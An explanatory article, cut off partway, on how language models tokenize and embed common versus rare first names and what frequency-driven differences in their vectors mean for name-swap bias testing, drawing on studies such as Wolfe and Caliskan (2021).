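# How Language Models Represent Common and Rare Names, and What the Differences Mean for Bias

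## How a language model represents a name, and where frequency comes in

A language model is a program that predicts text. It computes with numbers, so it has to turn a first name such as Nancy or Nichelle into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The vectors of common names differ from those of rare names in several measurable ways. Researchers have studied these representational gaps (systematic differences between the internal vectors of two groups of names) since about 2020, largely because they usually use names to test whether a model treats people differently by race or gender.

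In a 2004 field experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that job applicants with White-associated names received roughly 50% more callbacks than comparable applicants with Black-associated names. A name-swap test applies the same idea to a language model. The experimenter changes only the name in a text, such as a résumé, and compares the model's outputs. This isolates the effect of what a name suggests about a person only if the two names don't differ for the model in any other way. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, object that "matched names are not necessarily matched inputs". Emily and Emilee suggest much the same person to a human reader, but a model may receive Emily as one unit and Emilee as two.

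### From letters to a prediction

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words that the model processes as single items. The developers fix the list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, before training starts, and it is far too short to include every name.

Whether a string gets a place in the vocabulary depends on how often its parts occur together. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted a data-compression method called byte pair encoding, which many language models still use. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a body of text, merges that pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The paper's sample code runs ten merges on a toy text with four words: "newest" (six times), "low" (five), "widest" (three) and "lower" (twice). The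 pair "e" and "s" occurs nine times and no pair occurs more often, so it is merged first, and "est" soon follows. By the tenth merge, "newest" and "low" are single symbols, while "widest" is still in three pieces ("wi", "d", "est") and "lower" is in four ("low", "e", "r" and a mark for the end of the word).

A frequent name likewise tends to merge into one symbol, making it a single-token name, while a rare one stays in two or more pieces, making it a split name. The method lets a model spell any name, including one that never occurred in its training text. Names were part of the reason for inventing it. Of 100 rare words that Sennrich and colleagues examined in German text, 21 were names.

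Different tokenizers can split the same name differently. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) gives the example of "Nancy", which is one token in BERT (Google, 2018) but two, "N" and "ancy", in GPT-2 and RoBERTa (both 2019). BERT uses WordPiece, a method related to the byte pair encoding that GPT-2 and RoBERTa use. The number of tokens can also depend on where the name appears. GPT-2's tokenizer treats a word at the very start of a text and the same word after a space as different strings, and the split into "N" and "ancy" applies to the version without the space.

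Every token in the vocabulary has an input embedding, a fixed vector that the model looks up before processing any context. BERT therefore has a vector for Nancy. When GPT-2 receives the split form, it starts with one vector for "N", which also appears in many other words, and another for "ancy". It then has to combine them to represent the name.

The putting together happens in the layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as a running sum at each position in the text. Leaving out a rescaling step, each layer makes two additions to the vector x at a position:

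x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at other positions)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

The attention block brings in information from elsewhere in the text. It gives each position it can read a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and takes the weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Researchers have compared it to a memory in which patterns in the incoming vector retrieve stored vectors. After a few layers, the vector at the name's position is a contextual embedding, which combines information about the name and its surroundings. "Nancy" has the same input embedding in "my aunt Nancy" and "the French city of Nancy", but its contextual embeddings differ.

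In GPT-type models, each vector depends only on the text up to that point, so if a name opens the text, nothing that follows can change its vectors. BERT uses the text on both sides. When a GPT-type model splits a name into pieces, only the last piece's vector can reflect the whole name. An experimenter who compares Nancy with Nichelle has to choose between the vector of the last piece and an average over the pieces, and the choice can change the result.

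After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at each position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In the prompt "In one adjective, Nancy seems", which follows the wording of Nayeem and Rafiei, the model predicts the adjective from the vector at "seems". The name can influence that prediction only through information that attention carries over from the name's position.

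Frequency affects this process in two ways. It helps determine how many pieces the tokenizer splits a name into. It also determines how many opportunities the training procedure has to adjust the vectors involved, since each occurrence of the name in the training text provides one. The relevant measure is the name's training frequency, meaning how often it occurs in the text a model learned from, not how many people have the name.

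### Ways of looking inside

Most comparisons of vectors use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 and the vectors point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the sum is −12 + 12 = 0, so the vectors are at a right angle. Doubling a vector's length doesn't change the angle, so (6, 8) and (4, 3) also score 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

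Self-similarity is the average cosine between pairs of one name's contextual embeddings, taken from many sentences. Between-name similarity is the average cosine between the embeddings of different names in a group.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as associated gender, from a model's vectors. The line along which names differ by that property is called an attribute direction. An accurate probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that it gives no evidence that the model uses that information.

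A readout applies the model's final matrix to a vector from a middle layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. The simplest form is the logit lens. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) caution in *PatchLens* that the technique is only approximate, since later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

Activation editing changes a model's internal vectors while it runs to see whether the output changes. The experimenter can replace a vector with one from another prompt or add a direction to it. *MicroLens* (2026) covers both methods, calling the first activation patching and the second steering.

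The last method intervenes in the model, while the other three only observe it. In the standard example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but switches to "Paris" after the experimenter pastes in one vector from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. This is evidence that the vector has a causal effect on the answer. Edits have weaknesses too. An edit with no effect does not prove that the vector was irrelevant, because later parts of a network sometimes compensate for the change, as Ferrando and colleagues note. A crude edit can also push the model into states it would never reach on ordinary text.

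### Four properties that travel together

If a name-swap test finds that a model rates Emily above Lakisha, the two names may differ in how many people have them, how often they appear in the training data, how many tokens they take, and their association with race. Each difference could contribute to the result, and they are correlated. Names that more people have appear more often in text, and tokenizers tend to keep frequent strings as single tokens. An and Rudinger counted 608 names in Wikipedia and BooksCorpus, the two collections used to train BERT, and found that single-token names had a higher average frequency, while names split into two or more tokens had lower frequencies that were similar to one another. In US data, common, single-token names disproportionately belong to White men.

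The link with gender comes partly from how Americans name children. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) reports that the five most common first names were all predominantly male, even though women outnumbered men. Women have a greater variety of first names.

The correlations are loose, with some useful exceptions. Few people in the United States are named Barack, but the name appears very often in text. GPT-2 splits Nancy into multiple tokens even though it is a common name. Asian first names in An and Rudinger's data average 4.40 letters, compared with 6.48 for Black names and 6.41 for Hispanic names. They suspect that GPT-2 and RoBERTa keep a fairly large share of Asian names as single tokens because the names are short.

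| Property | How it could affect the output | What to hold fixed when testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bearers | Through text alone: more bearers, more mentions | Training frequency, after which little effect should remain |
| Training frequency | More practice on the name's vectors; a better chance of a single token | Token count, length, race and gender association |
| Token count | A single-token name has its own input embedding; the layers must assemble a split name | Training frequency, length, race and gender association |
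| Association with race or gender | Words that occur near the name in training text shape its vectors; naming customs and press coverage affect its length and frequency | Training frequency, token count |

Training frequency is the hardest of these to measure. Few developers publish their training text, and even when the text is available, a count can mislead because some names, such as Cloud, are also ordinary words. Nayeem and Rafiei matched their single-token and split names on length, race and gender association, and the number of voters with each name. Voter counts only roughly approximate training frequency. Nayeem and Rafiei could not observe how often each name occurred in training, so they do not claim that token count alone causes the differences they found.

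Some combinations of properties hardly exist, either. When An and Rudinger looked for Hispanic women's names that GPT-2 keeps whole, their source yielded eight.

Frequency affects token count, so a study that compares common and rare names with equal token counts measures only the effects frequency has by other routes. Similarly, if newspapers and websites write less about Black people, Black-associated names will be rarer in training text as a result, and a comparison at equal frequency will leave out part of what a Black applicant faces. That comparison is right for finding the mechanism, but it can underestimate how much worse off the applicant is. An and Rudinger make a related point about tokenization. Even if it turned out to be the main cause of unequal treatment, the treatment would still be unfair, and the discovery would only suggest where to look for a technical fix.

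### Where the names come from

Researchers take names, and the race and gender they assign to each name, from a handful of American lists. The oldest in common use consists of Social Security card applications for births in the United States after 1879. According to the Social Security Administration's *Background information for popular names*, the data include sex, year of birth and state of birth, but not race. Caitlin, Kaitlyn, Katelynn and four other spellings are counted as separate names, which is useful for work on tokenizers. The Administration withholds names with fewer than five occurrences.

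For data on race, many studies have relied on *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018), which lists 4,250 first names from mortgage applications of 2007 and 2010, with the applicants' race and ethnicity in six categories. The applications contained 91,526 different first names, but the list excludes nearly all of the rare ones because it required at least 30 observations per name. Tzioumis relaxed this minimum only for names whose bearers all belonged to one group. Mortgage applicants also differ from the general population. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* compares the data with the census and finds too many White and Asian people and too few Black and Hispanic people.

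Voter files include rarer names. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) covers about 136,000 first names from six Southern states where voters state their own race at registration. Asian and Hispanic Americans are badly under-represented in the data. The dataset pools seven files per state, so a voter who stayed registered throughout appears seven times, and a name that just meets the cutoff of 25 occurrences may belong to as few as four people. About 43% of the first names have between 25 and 49 occurrences.

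In April 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau published data on first names for the first time since 1990. *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) covers 53,615 first names with at least 100 bearers each. This threshold excludes some groups' names more than others. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) compared the census files with voter files from Florida and North Carolina and found that the missing names were disproportionately those common in immigrant-origin communities.

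*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian et al., 2024) cites a study of a century of Israeli registry data in which names with more than 100 bearers covered 91% of the population but made up under 3% of all names. An average that counts each name once is therefore mostly an average over rare names, and can be quite different from an average over people.

### Names as stand-ins for people

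Gautam and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that names are a poor measure of race or gender. Naming customs vary between countries and change over time, many names carry no clear signal, and people may not identify as others would guess from their names. Tools that guess race or gender from names had overall error rates between 4.6% and 86% when tested against the self-descriptions of nearly 20,000 authors. The tools misclassified people who identify as Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and North African 55 to 75% of the time, but White, Chinese or Korean people less than 10% of the time. Dropping ambiguous names does not help, because it changes who is in the sample. *Fair and Faithful Processing of Referring Expressions in English* (Gautam, 2026) makes the same criticism of fairness research that assumes a one-to-one match between names and their bearers' race and gender.

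The usual reply is that a study of a model's vectors measures what the model associates with a string such as "Lakisha" and makes no claim about people with that name. Such a study only needs the name to carry an association in text. Gautam and colleagues largely accept this. They consider it legitimate to show that a model links Madeleine with kindness or Marius with the pronoun "he", but illegitimate to draw conclusions about real people from their names alone. They call it "marginally acceptable" to study gender bias in general through experiments on invented people with, say, women's names. Most name-swap tests are of this kind.

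The reply covers the research on vectors better than it covers the conclusions people draw from it. Studies tend to pick names with strong racial associations because those give the clearest signal, but most Black Americans do not have such a name. When Tzioumis checked the mortgage list against 20,000 other applicants, most of the Black applicants had first names whose bearers were less than 20% Black. A finding about Lakisha and Jamal may hold for those names but be weak evidence of how the same model would treat a Black applicant named Michael.

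The harm can also be of two kinds. A representational harm occurs when a model ties the names of a disadvantaged group to negative or stereotyped attributes. An and Rudinger's BERT-based system, for example, links Nichelle with "violent" and Nancy with "quiet". An allocational harm occurs when a system gives out interviews, jobs or loans unequally. Representational harm can lead to allocational harm. Germans associate the name Kevin with a lower social class, and Gautam and colleagues suggest that a system with the same association could give Kevins worse service.

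A model may, however, have a negative association with a name and still rank applicants by their grades when it is given the grades. Conversely, applicants whose names are split into several tokens could lose interviews because a résumé screener forms the vectors for those names less reliably and scores them lower, even if no stereotype is involved.

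## Why training frequency changes a word's vectors

A language model begins training with random vectors. For each position it has to predict in a batch of text, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The training procedure then computes the gradient, which shows how to change each number in the model to make the correct tokens more probable, and makes a small change before moving on to the next batch. A token's final vectors depend on how many of these steps moved them and in which directions, and training frequency affects both. Most of the research concerns words in general, but it is relevant to names because many names are rare words.

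### Few updates for rare tokens

An input embedding affects the model's predictions only when its token occurs in the batch, so in every other batch its gradient as an input is zero. *TIDE* (2026) compares a token that occurs once in the training text with one that occurs about a million times, and estimates that the rare token's embedding accumulates at most a hundred-thousandth of the common token's gradient signal. The ratio depends on assumptions about the size of each update, but the gap would be large under any reasonable assumptions.

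*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measured when in training a model learned each token and found that it learned frequent tokens first and rare ones substantially later. Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks all of a model's weights a little at every step. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews research reporting that weight decay erodes rare tokens disproportionately, and that models are worse at copying rare tokens from earlier in a text, although the rule for copying is the same for every token.

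In *FRAGE*, Gong, He and colleagues (2018) examined the embeddings of a translation model and of word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. They counted the most frequent 20% of words as popular and the rest as rare. More than 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were also rare, and usually unrelated in meaning. In word2vec, the neighbours of "Peking" included "quickest", "multicellular" and "epigenetic", while "Beijing" was far away. The vectors of popular words had moved about twice as far during training as those of rare words. They then trained models with an added classifier that predicted from a word's embedding whether the word was rare or popular, and trained the embeddings to make the classifier less accurate. Performance improved on all four kinds of language task they tried, which suggests that the separation by frequency had hurt performance.

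The positions of rare and frequent words differ between models. Gong and colleagues found rare words near the origin (the point where all entries are zero) and popular words further out. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) reports that frequent words are near the centre in BERT's contextual embeddings, while rare words are near the centre in multilingual BERT. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) found that the embeddings of the most frequent tokens settled early in training, while those of rare tokens kept moving more. We can safely expect frequency to affect a new model's vectors, but we can't assume that rare names will have shorter or longer ones.

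### Pushed away as a wrong answer

A token also has an output vector, which is its row in the matrix that turns the model's last layer into scores. The score is the sum of the products of the entries of this vector, w, and the entries of the final vector at the position, h. At every position, each token in the vocabulary is either the right answer or a wrong one, and a training step changes w accordingly:

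right answer: w′ = w + η(1 − p)h

wrong answer: w′ = w − ηph

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the token, and η is a small step size. The correct token's vector moves towards h, and all the other tokens' vectors move away from it. A rare token is nearly always one of the others, so its vector nearly always moves away from h.

Some models use the same vector for a token's input embedding and its output vector, which is called weight tying. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) studied how this affects rare words. Suppose the final vectors at three positions are (1, 2), (1, −2) and (1, 0). If a token's vector moves away from all three by equal amounts, its overall direction is −(1, 2) − (1, −2) − (1, 0) = (−3, 0). The second entries cancel, and the first entries add up because they are the same in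 all three vectors. Every other token that is wrong at these positions moves in the same way, whatever it means.

Gao and colleagues proved that the vector of a token that never occurs will move away without limit during training if some direction points away from all the model's final vectors. Such a direction exists exactly when the origin lies outside the smallest convex region containing those vectors, and they argue that the rescaling step inside transformers makes this very likely. Their result for rare tokens is similar but weaker. Two rare words are missing from almost the same sentences, so training moves their vectors in almost the same way and they tend to end up close together. In the translation model that Gao and colleagues examined, nearly all pairs of word embeddings had a positive cosine. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) cites a finding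 by Yu and colleagues that the embeddings of rare tokens cluster in one direction early in training and then appear to pull the other embeddings the same way.

The clearest recent example comes from tokens that a model never uses. *To See the Unseen* (2026) compared 99 such tokens in Google's Gemma 3 models with 100 randomly chosen used ones. In the smallest model, the unused tokens' vectors had an average cosine of 0.79 with one another, compared with 0.06 for the used tokens. In the largest, the averages were 0.29 and 0.01. Even a rare name is sometimes the correct next token, so its vector should be less extreme than an unused token's.

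The effect of the pushes depends on their size as well as their number. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) notes that each push is proportional to p, the probability the model gives the token. Because p is tiny for a rare token, the few positions where that token is the correct one often dominate its gradient. Rough arithmetic shows when the pushes can still outweigh the pulls. An untrained model with 50,000 tokens gives each a probability of about 1/50,000. A token that is correct once in a million positions then receives one pull of size 1 and a million pushes that add up to 20. Once the model has learned how rare the token is, p averages about one in a million and the pushes add up to only 1. The pushes should therefore have the strongest effect early in training.

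In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) trained a tied model with about a billion parameters and found that the output side supplied about 70% of the gradient to the shared vectors in the first 1,000 steps. They also compared a finished tied model with an untied one, using a linear transformation to align their vectors. The tied vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output vectors but only 0.53 with its input embeddings. Each comparison rests on a single training run.

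BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the models used in much of the research on names, tie their vectors, which means that each token has the same vector for input and output. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models keep the two separate. In an untied model, the pushes on a rare token's output vector don't affect its input embedding, which should therefore stay close to its random starting point. Random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly at right angles to one another. The input embeddings of rare tokens may thus be unusually alike in BERT and unusually different in a large current model, even though the tokens were equally rare in both models' training data.

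### Assembling a split word

A rare name often partly avoids these problems because it is split into pieces that are frequent and have well-trained embeddings. The early layers still have to combine these pieces, a process researchers call detokenization.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for the results of this process in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They took words that the tokenizer keeps whole, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked whether the vector at the last piece was closer to the input embedding of "cats" than to that of any other token. By layer 15, this was true of more than 80% of the words. Words that the tokenizer itself splits have no whole-word embedding to compare with, so they pasted the last piece's vector into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors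 from layers 5 to 7, the model spelled out the right word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer. The model may never form a whole-word vector for these words, or it may form one that this test cannot recover.

Splitting a familiar word does little harm as long as the model can combine the pieces into a representation of the word. When Kaplan and colleagues asked Llama 2 for the capitals of countries, it answered 95% correctly with the country names whole and 88% with the names artificially split. They then deleted the feed-forward outputs that carried the country's name, found in about 5% of layers, and accuracy fell to 41%. Deleting the same number of random feed-forward outputs reduced accuracy to 74%.

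Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* to trace how a model combines the pieces of a split word. They scored each split by the cosine similarity between the intact word's vector and the vector at the split's last piece near the end of the network. "Po" + "or" scored 0.91, while "err" + "or" scored 0.48. The two words share their last piece, so any difference must come from the first one. Copying one attention output at the second layer from the higher-scoring word to the lower-scoring one closed 53% of the gap on average across 6,409 pairs of this kind. In pairs that shared the first piece instead, the same edit closed 1% of the gap, and copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward block combines it with the last one.

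Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested. Models with the rotary position encoding that Llama uses took one to five layers to combine a word's pieces, while those that learn a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, took five to ten. Words with more pieces needed more layers. In Llama 2, two pieces were mostly combined by layer 2 and six pieces by layer 6. A researcher who takes a split name's vector from an early layer may therefore be measuring it before the pieces are fully combined.

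When the model fails to assemble a split word, its predictions change. Given "advance" + "d", Llama 2 continued with "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun a new word. The model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time for the best-scoring fifth of splits, compared with 24% for the worst-scoring fifth. These were all ordinary words that have their own token. Busigin and Pinter stress that their method cannot test proper names that the tokenizer always splits, because those names have no intact version to compare against.

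### A component that all vectors share

In most language models, the vectors of all words point in broadly the same direction because they share a large component. This property, called anisotropy, inflates every cosine. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at a right angle, so their cosine is 0. Adding (0, 0, 3) to both gives (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3). The sum of the products is now 9 and both lengths are √10, so the cosine is 9/10 = 0.9. If the original cosine had been 0.5, it would have risen to 0.95. The shared component shrinks a difference of 0.5 between two pairs of words to 0.05, so a small gap in raw cosines can reflect a substantial difference.

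Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the effect in BERT, GPT-2 and an older model called ELMo. In GPT-2, the contextual embeddings of two random words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and of nearly 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted this baseline from each word's self-similarity:

adjusted self-similarity = self-similarity − average cosine between random words in the same layer

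If a word's self-similarity is 0.95 and the baseline is 0.99, the adjusted value is −0.04, which means the word's own embeddings are less alike than those of unrelated words. The adjustment makes layers and models easier to compare, but it doesn't change the gap between common and rare words within a layer because it subtracts the same number from both.

The adjusted self-similarity fell from the lower layers to the upper ones in all three models. The vectors that varied most with context belonged to words like "the", "of" and "to", rather than to words with many meanings, such as "bank". Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of contexts a word appears in, rather than its number of senses, drives this variation. Words like "the" and "of" are also among the most frequent in English, so the finding doesn't separate the effect of frequency from that of variety.

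### Frequent words seem less alike than they are

The main evidence on frequency itself comes from BERT. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) estimated each word's training frequency from Wikipedia and BookCorpus, and compared BERT's cosines with human judgements. They used 5,423 pairs of sentences that share a word, and experts had labelled whether the word meant the same thing in both. For each sentence, they averaged the word's vectors over the last four layers, then took the cosine between the pair's two averages.

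More frequent words had lower cosines between their vectors in two sentences, whether or not the meaning was the same in both. Frequency alone accounted for 13 to 14% of the variation in cosine. The effect remained after Zhou and colleagues controlled for the word's number of dictionary senses, whether it was a noun or a verb, and whether it had the same form in both sentences. They also counted any cosine above 0.8 as indicating the same meaning and compared the results with expert judgments. Among the most frequent tenth of examples, the experts judged 54% to have the same meaning, but only 25% had cosines above the cutoff. A second dataset, with human ratings from 1 to 10, showed the same tendency even between different words.

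Zhou and colleagues traced this to the space that a word's contextual embeddings occupy. For each of 39,621 words, they took ten sentences and computed the smallest sphere enclosing the word's ten vectors. The sphere's radius rose with training frequency, with a correlation of 0.62. In a smaller sample, frequency alone explained 48% of the variation in radius, and frequency and number of senses together explained 58%. An earlier study, *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021), had found the same pattern by training a classifier to guess a word from one of its contextual embeddings. Rare words were easier to identify.

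A two-dimensional example shows why a larger sphere can lower the cosine. Take a circle whose centre is 10 units from the origin, and a comparison word whose vector just touches its edge. With a radius of 2, every point in the circle lies within 23° of that vector. With a radius of 4, some points are up to 47° away. If the cutoff is a cosine of 0.8, or 37°, every point in the small circle passes but some in the large one fail. Zhou and colleagues offer this as intuition and note that it doesn't explain why a frequent word is less similar to itself across contexts, which they attribute to frequent words being less anisotropic.

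The distortion is hard to remove. Adding frequency to a linear model that predicts human ratings from cosine raised the explained variation only from 44.3% to 44.6%. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) describes a later method that discounts the length of a word's vector by its frequency and reports that it works well.

### Rich and poor countries

Country names are a closer parallel to personal names, because they are all the same kind of word and their frequencies follow a social hierarchy. *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) found a correlation of 0.82 between how often a country's name occurs in BERT's training text and the country's gross domestic product. Frequency also explained 38% of the variation in the number of tokens per name. Names that BERT keeps as a single token occurred about 75,000 times on average, compared with about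 4,300 times for names it splits into four or more tokens.

Among the 134 single-token country names, the rarest tenth had an average between-name similarity of 0.610, against 0.582 for the most frequent tenth. Haiti had a cosine of at least 0.7 with 59 other countries, and France with only 21. Newspapers and encyclopedias write about rich and poor countries differently, which could have produced the gap, so Zhou and colleagues also placed all the names in identical sentences. The effect persisted but was modest, with frequency explaining 8% of the variation in a country's average similarity to the others in natural sentences and 9% in the identical ones.

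When Zhou and colleagues averaged the token vectors of each name, names split into several tokens were more alike than single-token names (0.668 against 0.628), but when they used only the first token's vector, split names were less alike (0.589 against 0.625). Averaging also shortens the vectors, since entries of opposite sign partly cancel.

BERT was also worse at producing the rarer names. Zhou and colleagues hid single-token country names in sentences from Wikipedia and had BERT predict them. It was right 42% of the time for frequent names and 26% for infrequent ones. Given a sentence with a blank for the poorest country in the world, it predicted China, India and Brazil. They then gave BERT extra training on 1,000 sentences for each of 20 countries. Accuracy rose by 13% for those countries and fell by 3% for the others. This is better evidence of causation than the correlations, but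 it concerns BERT's predictions. The researchers did not report whether the vectors became more distinct.

### How often a fact has to occur

A model also needs repeated exposure to a word to learn what goes with it. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied about two dozen factual relations, such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument. For each relation, they used eight examples to fit one linear formula, o ≈ Ws + b, where s is the subject's vector in a middle layer and o is the vector from which the model predicts the answer. They tested the formula by using it to edit the subject's vector, for instance to make the model output "guitar" instead of "trumpet" as Miles Davis's instrument.

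The edits worked more than 90% of the time once the subjects and answers of a relation had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether the model reached that number early or late in training. Success correlated more strongly with joint occurrences (0.82) than with subject frequency alone (0.66).

These are averages over whole relations, so they don't imply that a model learns a given fact at its thousandth occurrence. A model can know facts it does not represent in this way. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing five examples, but the edits worked in only 44% of cases. Merullo and colleagues left out looser associations, such as the one between pilots and men, which are closer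 to the associations a first name carries.

### What to expect of names

If names behave like other words, a rare name should have higher self-similarity than a common one, and rare names should be more alike as a group. A 2021 study of 3,757 names, which was later corrected, tested both predictions. Frequency alone could produce these differences between groups' names, without any stereotype in the training text. White men have a disproportionate share of the common names in US data, so other groups' names would have higher self-similarity on average.

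The name Barack is frequent in text, but most of its occurrences concern one man and a limited range of subjects, so it could help separate the effect of frequency from that of variety of context. Its self-similarity should be about as low as that of an equally frequent name with many bearers if the number of training updates matters most, and higher if Ethayarajh is right about variety.

When a name is split into pieces, the vector at the last piece should resemble those of other names with the same ending until the model has combined the pieces, which takes more layers in GPT-2 than in Llama. If the model fails to combine them, the resemblance may last through every layer.

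A rare name also seldom appears alongside any particular occupation, place or trait in the training text. The model's associations with it may therefore come largely from the name's pieces and from similar names, and so reflect the group. If so, racial and gender associations could weigh more heavily in the vectors of rare names than in those of common names, which have many bearers and appear in more varied text. The findings on facts and country names make this plausible but do not test it.

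## The 2021 study of 3,757 names in four models, and its correction

In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) compared American first names in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. They reported that tokenizers split rare names more often, that the vectors of rare names vary less from sentence to sentence, and that BERT associates the rarer names of minority groups with unpleasant words. They also argued that the models overfit rare names, meaning that the names' vectors are too closely tied to the few training sentences that contained them. A correction in November 2022 removed much of the support for that claim.

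### The names and the sentences

The names come from Tzioumis's list of mortgage applicants. Wolfe and Caliskan labeled each name with the racial group its bearers most often chose for themselves, and took its gender from Social Security data on births in 1990. The labels fit most names fairly well. For more than 80% of the names, at least 70% of bearers identified with a single racial group. About 30% of the names had both male and female bearers, but most of these were much more common in one gender. The two sources cover different generations, since people born in 1990 were at most 20 when the last of these applicants applied for mortgages.

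Three-quarters of the names belong mostly to White people. Only 37 belong mostly to Black women and 32 to Black men, so any figure for Black names is based on a few dozen names. These names are also relatively common, because the mortgage list leaves out nearly all rare ones.

Wolfe and Caliskan estimated how often each name appeared in training by counting names in rebuilt versions of the models' training corpora. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and more than 11,000 free online books, GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and T5 on a cleaned-up crawl of the web. XLNet's training text combined BERT's sources with news articles and two web crawls. White men's names were the most frequent in every corpus they processed, and Black and Hispanic women's names were the least.

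They then took 1,000 sentences from Reddit that contain the name Taylor and replaced Taylor with each of the other names. Every name appears in the same 1,000 contexts, so differences between the names' vectors can't come from differences between the test sentences. In ordinary text, they could come from the sentences, because a common name appears in more kinds of sentence than a rare one. However, some sentences will suit some names badly. If Taylor is a surname or a famous singer in the original sentence, the sentence may make little sense with Guadalupe in it.

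### Which names stay whole

The share of single-token names varied greatly between groups:

| Group | Names | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,216 | 61.9% | 53.5% | 32.8% | 59.0% |
| Black men | 32 | 56.3% | 43.8% | 21.9% | 53.1% |
| Asian men | 263 | 33.1% | 37.6% | 19.8% | 39.2% |
| Hispanic men | 243 | 32.9% | 24.3% | 11.9% | 33.7% |
| White women | 1,621 | 30.8% | 21.1% | 12.2% | 26.2% |
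| Asian women | 156 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 19.9% | 30.8% |
| Hispanic women | 189 | 12.2% | 8.5% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Black women | 37 | 8.1% | 54.1% | 2.7% | 16.2% |

BERT keeps 61.9% of White men's names whole but only 8.1% (three of 37) of Black women's. Gender matters at least as much as race here, since Black men's names stay whole nearly as often as White men's and almost twice as often as White women's. GPT-2 keeps 20 of the 37 Black women's names whole, a slightly higher share than for White men. Wolfe and Caliskan do not discuss this exception to their statement that every model keeps White men's names whole more often than any other group's.

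Wolfe and Caliskan express most of their results as Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. It ranks the names by each of two quantities and compares the ranks. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n³ − n)

Here d is the difference between a name's two ranks, and n is the number of names. Suppose four names rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by frequency and 4, 2, 3, 1 by some other quantity. The differences are 3, 0, 0 and 3, their squares add up to 18, and ρ is 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. ρ ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones.

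The correlation between a name's training frequency and its being a single token was 0.835 in BERT, 0.792 in XLNet, 0.772 in GPT-2 and 0.630 in T5. These values are close to the highest possible. The shares in the table imply that BERT keeps about 1,500 of the names whole, or 40%. Because a name can only be whole or split, many names tie, and even a tokenizer that kept exactly the most frequent 40% whole would reach a correlation of only about 0.85. In BERT, then, the frequent names and the single-token names are almost the same set, which makes it hard to tell the effect of frequency from that of splitting.

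### How much a name's vector varies

Wolfe and Caliskan measured self-similarity with the formula that Ethayarajh had introduced:

s(w) = (sum of cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) over all i ≠ j) / (n² − n)

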